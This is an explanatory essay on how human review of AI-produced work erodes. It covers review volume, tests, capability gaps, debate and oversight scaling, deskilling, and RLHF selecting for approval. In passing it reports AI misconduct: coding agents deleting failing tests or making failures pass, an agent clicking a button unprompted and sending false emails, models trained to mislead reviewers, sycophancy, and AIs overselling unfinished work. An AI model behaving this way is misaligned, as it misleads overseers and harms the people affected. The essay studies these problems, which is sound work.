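By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

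The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while humans still approved about half without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

The company's reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, roughly 39 received a human comment and 11 received no human review. By the end there were 310, of which roughly 65 received a human comment and 99 received no human review.

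The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silently approving twice as many pull requests. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but this pattern is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without it. The drop in comments that Yu and colleagues found in public projects may partly have the same cause, since a reviewer with a longer queue has less time to comment, even without fatigue.

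The decline in review affected all the company's code, including what people still wrote themselves, and reviewers did not check AI-authored code less closely than the rest. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review. The AI-authored requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

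He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. After merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a team can undo a change only after noticing a problem, and neither measure covers outages, hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. The results could mean that human review caught few serious errors to begin with, that automated review now catches them, or that the errors have yet to surface.

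The size of the increase may explain much of why this company left changes unread while the firms in Chen and Stratton's study read more slowly. If the team in the opening example went from 40 to 49 changes a day, in line with the 23% average in Chen and Stratton's data, it would need another 4.5 hours of review, which its members might find by writing less code. A threefold increase would require another 40 hours. The company had also set a public target for merged pull requests, which a long queue would have kept it from reaching. No study has tested which of the two mattered more.

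Vendors report larger effects. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* quotes a 2026 report by Faros, which sells engineering analytics. Faros found that under high AI adoption, median review time increased by 441% and 31% more pull requests merged with no human review. The second figure is hard to interpret without the total number of merged pull requests. If that total grew by 50%, the unreviewed share would have fallen.

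### Are AI-written changes worse?

Leaving some of the agents' work unread might be reasonable if agents made far fewer serious errors than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by humans, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, developers had undone 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate.

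Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for humans, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear. The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and between one and four hours for other agents'.

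By contrast, a CodeRabbit study found more issues in AI-assisted code. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated tools flagged an average of 10.8 issues per pull request across 320 written with AI's help, compared with 6.5 across 150 written by humans. CodeRabbit sells a product that finds such issues. It also admitted that it had trouble verifying who had written the code, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

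Both results could be correct, because developers never have to undo a mistake that a reviewer caught before merging. People may also have given the agents easier tasks, which would make the agents look better in Kraishan's comparison. Newer models have replaced the agents in both studies, so neither study gives a reliable error rate for code written now. But even if an agent's change is as safe as a human's, a team that accepts three times as many changes without reading more of them will let more errors through.

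### Can tests replace reading?

Some programmers think that reading every line was never the main safeguard. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) recalls that human review sometimes caught bugs but mostly dealt with style preferences and other developers' egos. No number of review rounds ever guaranteed a bug-free release, and AI can now do more rounds easily.

Martin has made it a rule not to read any code. To build a service that reports football scores, Martin would first write down the requirements: the scores must match the real game, requests must take less than 200 milliseconds, and no passwords may leak. Agents would then write the code and the tests. Automated rules would block common kinds of bad code, and models that didn't write the code would review it. Finally, Martin would try the finished program as a user.

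Companies can then add two safeguards that limit the disruption from faults reviewers miss. In a staged release, a new version goes to a small group of users first and reaches everyone only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring tracks crashes, delays and other signs of trouble, so engineers can quickly restore the old version. Suppose a fault would otherwise affect all users for eight hours. If it reaches only 1% of users and engineers remove it within half an hour, the total disruption is 1,600 times smaller.

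This argument is strong for faults that cause visible trouble and that engineers can reverse. A tired reader may miss a mistake that crashes the program, but a test that runs the faulty code will catch it. The stable results at the company that He and colleagues studied are what we would expect if other safeguards had taken over much of the work, although they do not prove it.

Tests have a different weakness, which is that they check only what somebody thought to specify. GitHub warns that code can pass every test and still be wrong, for instance by omitting a permission check in a situation that no test covers. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, the tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Martin guards against this by keeping control of the requirements and the final trial, but admits to not having fully worked out how to keep the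 requirements accurate at this speed.

According to GitHub, some coding agents respond to a failing test by deleting it or by adding a command that makes the failure count as a success. An agent may do this simply to finish its task, without hiding anything. The edit is visible in the pull request, but somebody has to look at that part to catch it.

Staged release and monitoring catch only problems that produce visible symptoms. A crash shows up within minutes, but a missing permission check may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it, and the attacker's requests may look like normal use. Some damage also can't be reversed. Boonstra asked an agent to create a button, and the agent then clicked it without being told to. It connected to an outdated system with no email safeguards, and 50 colleagues received false messages. Monitoring could have stopped further messages but not recalled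 the ones already sent.

People also learn how a system works by reading its code. Martin accepts that giving this up is a loss, and that teams will have to find another way to spread the knowledge. Otherwise, fewer people on a team will be able to work out why something failed, or review the changes that the team still considers too risky to accept unread.

Software is unusually easy to check without reading it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that programs can verify software automatically and that its errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. A law firm whose agents draft 90 contracts a day cannot run a set of tests on them or try them on 1% of its clients. A badly worded clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. The firm's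 lawyers are as short of time as the software team, but they have far fewer other ways to catch errors if they stop reading.

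## Can people judge work that is beyond their own ability?

If a 30-page contract depends on Brazilian tax law, a lawyer who has never studied that law won't recognize the dangerous clause, even with a free week to read it. Similarly, the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

The capability gap is the difference between what an AI can produce and what its reviewer can judge. When it widens, the detection rate falls even if a rested reviewer examines everything. But a reviewer doesn't need to be as capable as the AI, just as anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to make a key. How far an AI can surpass its reviewer before review fails depends largely on how hard the work is to check.

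### Work that is hard to produce but easy to check

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a standard example from computer science to introduce the problem of supervising a stronger AI. A logical formula contains many variables, each either true or false, and the task is to say whether some combination of values makes the whole formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, which is too many for a person to try. If an AI answers "yes", it can supply a combination that works, and a person can substitute the values and check without knowing how the AI found them.

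If the AI answers "no", there is no such combination to show, and computer scientists know of no short proof that works in every case. Reviewers often face the same difficulty. If someone claims that a program crashes on a certain input, a reviewer can check by running it. But approving the program means accepting that it has no serious faults, and no single test can establish that.

Mathematical proofs used to be hard to check as well. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof, which turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had said in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked approachable and clear, but that he had not yet studied it carefully.

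In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a correct proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof then passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Experts at Stanford who had settled a special case of the conjecture in August also read the proof and began writing a shorter explanation. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and other people had understood it.

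Lean also works when nobody has had time to understand the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic models had produced the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take about 197 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

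Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then verified the proof. People still had to judge whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. They only had to understand a short statement and the definitions behind it, a tiny fraction of the 17 million lines.

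In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observes that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had to be retracted. He expects that mathematicians will probably need years to work out the ideas in the proof and explain them in their own terms.

A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but people can still misjudge what follows from it. After PSI's announcement, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. As Aaronson pointed out, the theorem rules out only one type of quantum speedup, which most experts had not expected to exist. Lean could not have caught this mistake, because the professor's conclusion was not part of the proof.

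Most work also lacks an exact statement of what would make it correct. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis long before an AI proved it. A manager who asks an agent for "a secure login page" has not specified what the page should do in every situation. Somebody could write a formal specification and require a proof that the code meets it, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether the specification covers everything "secure" should mean. The specification would be much shorter than the code, but it may be just as hard to get right.

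### Work that needs judgement

For some work, nobody can write down what a correct answer would look like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and models judge such work, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

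At first, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another on the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, so for most pairs of proposals the experts had no clear shared view.

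Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the easier cases, keeping 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77% by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater and counting how often the same proposal won. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs.

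The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most other models did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but also scored near chance, so skill at those tests evidently did not carry over to this kind of judgement. A person who can't tell which proposal is better would gain little from asking one of these models.

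The human figure may underestimate what experts can do. One reader of the online post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. They might agree more often after a day's thought. But agreement doesn't prove them right, because researchers with similar training can share the same mistaken preferences. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which project in each pair turns out better. Without known outcomes, erosion is also hard to measure for such work. Researchers can plant a dangerous command and count how many reviewers catch it, but they can't plant a bad research idea unless they know for certain that it's bad.

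Judging is more reliable when the reviewer has already worked on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to processors for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without help. One or more of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

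The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals for detecting when a model's data had changed. When these failed, it concluded that no signal of that kind would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had tested its idea on traits that seemed hand-picked, and its reviewer found the paper so dense and hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

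Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents even dropped their more impressive claims when experiments contradicted them. The flaws were therefore visible, but only a reviewer who knew the subject well could see how serious they were. AI reviewing tools raised many of the same objections, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

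These reviewers had spent months answering the same question themselves, and each review still took days. Checking the work well was nearly as hard here as producing it. Few organisations can afford such reviewers, and none exist for questions that nobody has studied yet. Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

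The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own approach. But the low scores fit with the results of a newer test on different work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Specialists can apparently still recognise weak AI work in their own field. The capability gap is a more pressing problem for reviewers who know less, and it could affect specialists too as models improve.

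### Helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them, sometimes using weaker models as stand-ins for the people. In debate, the best-known proposal, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have found the answer alone decides which side argued more convincingly.

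Debate could help with the claims that are hardest to check. Suppose an AI concludes that a 10,000-line program has no security flaws. A reviewer can't confirm this by looking at any single line. But a second AI, which wins the debate if it finds a flaw, might point to line 6,214 and describe an input that exposes a password. The reviewer then has one specific claim to check. If the first AI replies that another part of the program blocks this input, the reviewer can look there next. If the second AI is good at finding flaws and finds nothing convincing, the reviewer has some reason to trust the program.

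In theory, debate can greatly expand the range of problems a judge can settle. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that such results show only how a judge could certify a correct answer. They leave open how to train a model to give correct answers.

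The theory also assumes a judge who can reliably decide the last step of the argument, but real people make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

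Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The adviser argued for the false statement as often as the true one, so an adviser that is usually right would presumably help more. Groups whose members cast weighted votes after a debate did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Reading a debate improved the judges' accuracy, but individuals still chose the false statement 42% of the time and groups about a third of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those error rates would be unacceptable for a reviewer deciding whether to approve a drug trial or a change to a power grid. The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and the judges were not experts, so longer debates before better-informed judges might improve accuracy further.

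Debate has had mixed results with AI models as judges. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate works. Weaker models judged whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct, either after hearing only the stronger model's defence or after also hearing from a critic.

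Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and all the problems had answers that a program could verify. But the result suggests that although a critic can show a reviewer where to look, the reviewer must still be able to check whether the objection is right.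 A lawyer who knows no Brazilian tax law might not be able to do that, even when two AI systems argue about the relevant clause.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. The study treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rates both with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Under the standard Elo formula, the weaker side's chance of winning is:

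chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Two equal players each win half the time. The weaker player's chance of winning drops to 36% with a gap of 100 Elo points, 24% with 200, 9% with 400 and 1% with 800. So oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap widens, with no particular point at which it breaks down.

The gap in this formula is the difference in skill at a particular game. Engels estimates how far general ability translates into that skill, and the answer varies from game to game. This matters a great deal for the results. Given a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels estimates the following chances of success:

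| Oversight game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The percentages fall further for stronger systems. They apply to nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but an error at any step can undermine the later ones. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

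These games are harder for the overseer than ordinary review, because the stronger side is trying to win. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer has to find a deliberately planted flaw. Honest mistakes aren't designed to escape notice, so reviewers should catch more of them at the same capability gap, unless training to win human approval has made the mistakes harder to see. The percentages are therefore better evidence about deliberate subversion than about erosion. But a wider gap probably makes honest mistakes harder to catch too, since a reviewer who understands less of the work will recognise fewer of them.

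Reviewers mostly do not have these aids yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. It also finds no research on how to extend human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. Taking one person through a debate about one answer would not solve that problem, because the person still has to read the debate.

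### How reviewers lose skill

The capability gap can also widen because the reviewer gets worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the live video. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

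Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations from before the software arrived and 22.4% of those from after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

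The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so something else that changed over the winter could explain the result. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period (including those with AI), 74% more than in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have had less time or energy for each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, so that fewer had adenomas to find.

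Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to the software's markings and searched less actively without them. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that reliance on AI could leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Attention might return after a few weeks without the software, whereas a lost skill could take much longer to relearn. The study did not test which happened. An experiment could separate the effect of AI from those of workload and patients by randomly assigning doctors to months with or without AI, then testing all of them on the same recorded examinations. Retesting the doctors after a break from the software would show how quickly they recover.

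The study also didn't measure review, since the doctors had no AI output to check. It is relevant because a doctor who uses the software still has to find the growths it fails to mark, which requires the same kind of search. If that ability declines by a fifth, as the drop from 28.4% to 22.4% would suggest, doctors would catch fewer of the growths that the software misses. The study is a reason to test reviewers' skills regularly, but it is too weak to show how quickly AI erodes them.

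Reviewers do not always notice when they lack the knowledge to judge a piece of work, because they can fall back on easier signs of quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that an agent would follow its plan. They also relied too heavily on AI when they moved slightly outside their expertise, for example to an unfamiliar programming language. Agents make such moves easier by letting developers produce working code in a language they have not learned to read well.

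Beginners may never acquire the skills that experienced reviewers risk losing. Programmers have traditionally learned to spot faults by writing code, breaking it and finding out why. Someone who delegates this work to AI from the start may become a reviewer without that practice. The Polish study cannot show how serious this risk is, because all its doctors had learned to find growths long before they had help from AI.

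## Can training on human approval make errors harder to see without any intent to deceive?

Review can also get worse even when the reviewers' skills haven't changed, because training can remove the errors they would notice and leave the ones they miss. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can't rate every answer, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer and score it accordingly.

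The ratings record what people approved, which isn't always correct. When a rater misses an error, the wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one. If it also sounds more confident than a right answer, it may get more.

### How training selects for approval

Suppose a model can answer questions in a plain or polished style. Its plain answers are right 80% of the time, and raters catch half of the errors. Its polished answers are right 75% of the time, but they sound so assured that raters catch only a fifth of the errors.

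| Out of 100 answers | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 75 |
| Wrong, and the rater notices | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong, and the rater approves | 10 | 20 |
| Approved in total | 90 | 95 |

Training favours the polished style because raters approve it more often. Twice as many errors then get past the raters, even though they are as careful as before. A developer who tracks only the approval rate sees an improvement.

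Training favours the polished style because raters catch a smaller share of its errors. If they caught half of the errors in both styles, they would approve only 87.5% of the polished answers, and training would favour the plain style, which is more accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of RLHF in which training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

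new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the reward model gives every plain answer 0.90 and every polished answer 0.95, and the model being trained starts by using each style half the time. After training, it uses the polished style 73% of the time if β = 20 and 95% of the time if β = 60. A small difference in approval can therefore lead a model to use one style for nearly all its answers.

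Shapira and colleagues used this formula to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They proved that even light training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting the user.

One experiment measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. Researchers took factual questions and added a hint from the user in favour of a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

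They then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting for approval from a larger set of answers increased sycophancy on the large minority of prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the rest.

### Experiments with human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, too little time to read the whole text. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The reviewers did not know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

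The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such texts, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

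| Task | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The answers were barely more correct after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and "unsure" counts as catching the error. Lack of effort does not explain the decline, since reviewers used the full three minutes for both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

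Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, they were consistent and backed by more convincing invented evidence. The faulty programs became more tangled, so reviewers couldn't follow them and relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

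A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems in the training code. It cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the text. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

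They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun that experiment without these limits.

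Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic for human evaluation. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since human raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, but a weaker one of cutting the text for the model that has to answer. The experiments are good evidence of what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, but ordinary RLHF probably misleads people less than these results suggest. Developers may come closer to Wen's conditions as they train AI on work that raters can't judge.

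*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language increased too. On political topics, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 4.1%.

### Sycophancy as a problem for reviewers

Reviewers who doubt an answer often ask the AI whether it is sure. This check is useful only if the reply depends on whether the doubt is justified. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after users disagreed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that safety methods that rely on repeated human correction could backfire if each correction adds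 pressure to agree.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeatedly pressed GPT-5.4-mini to accept wrong answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model still gave the right answer at the end 59.6% of the time. Instructing it to put accuracy above agreement raised this to 81.9%, and instructing it to agree with the user lowered it to 8.7%. All the versions scored 53–54% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the instructions mainly changed how easily the model gave way.

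Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy topics with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. Training on these ratings would penalize the accuracy-first version, even though it best resisted false claims.

However, the policy topics had no correct answers, so people may have disliked the version's tone rather than its accuracy. The versions told to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. When another 198 people used the AI to improve their emails, the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably. The study shows that approval is a poor guide to a model's reliability, but it does not show that sycophancy harmed anyone's work.

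The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example from a released product. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new signal from users' clicks, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The trial before release relied partly on the same kind of clicks, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoy. OpenAI's release process had no separate test for sycophancy.

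Raters might learn to distrust a persuasive AI if they found out which of its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of wrong advice 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one with the bad record 48%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

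Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for wrong answers, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces an assistant that does this. But the results suggest that people won't necessarily notice such an assistant through experience alone. Someone who rates a chatbot's medical or legal answers may never find out which ones were wrong.

### When careless approvals become training data

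Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the erosion of review could reinforce itself. A tired user might approve an agent's plan because the explanation reads well, even though an alert user might have rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar plans, with confident summaries, fewer interruptions and less detail. Such plans are easier to skim, so the next user checks them less carefully and approves more bad ones.

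There is evidence for parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, although fatigue may not have been the cause. Companies also train AI on people's reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns users' reactions to its coding agent into rewards. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. It also trains its autocomplete system, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. In both cases, though, users are reacting to code, not approving an agent's plans or commands.

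Poor ratings can also change what a model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). But raters can be inconsistent because they have no settled opinion, so this isn't evidence about tired raters in particular.

The rest of the loop is conjecture. Nobody has shown that approvals from tired users train models to produce work that is easier to skim, or that such work weakens later reviews enough to keep the loop going. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users show more signs of fatigue. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on approvals from the start of users' sessions and another on approvals from the end, then compare how many of each copy's errors a fresh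 group of reviewers catches.

Developers can also interrupt the loop. Cursor runs each new version of its agent through a set of tests before release. Jackson and colleagues argue that people who are trying to get work done are hard to fool, and that each trick the agent learns becomes a bug report. Cursor's agent once learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the agent making fewer edits and changed the reward. But this defence depends on somebody noticing the problem. In one of Cursor's tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after retraining, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures would not reveal a hidden security flaw, because the flawed edit would also stay in the code and draw no complaint.

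### How selection for approval differs from deception

Training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to see even if the model has no information about its reviewers and no goal of misleading them. Birds eat the moths they can see, so over many generations moths become harder to see, though no moth knows what a bird looks for. Similarly, a model that writes every answer in the same assured tone, right or wrong, can get more approval without planning to hide its errors. This counts as erosion because the review would fail even if the AI were indifferent to whether anyone was looking.

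Tools for detecting deliberate deception may therefore miss the problem. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This type of detector had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the programs written after RLHF. The model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the detector may not transfer from one model to another.

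It is harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive when its behaviour depends on what a reviewer can check. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. This is based on one researcher's experience, not a measurement. Training on human approval would produce this pattern, because raters catch false claims on easy tasks and training then removes them there. A model that worked out which claims its reviewer was unlikely to check would also produce it.

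*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that training rewards behaviour, and quite different motivations can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not show whether a model intends to deceive. A model that sounds confident might have picked up a habit, or it might be pursuing reward as a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model need not be hostile to its reviewers, but if it knowingly hides an error to win their approval, it is deceiving them.

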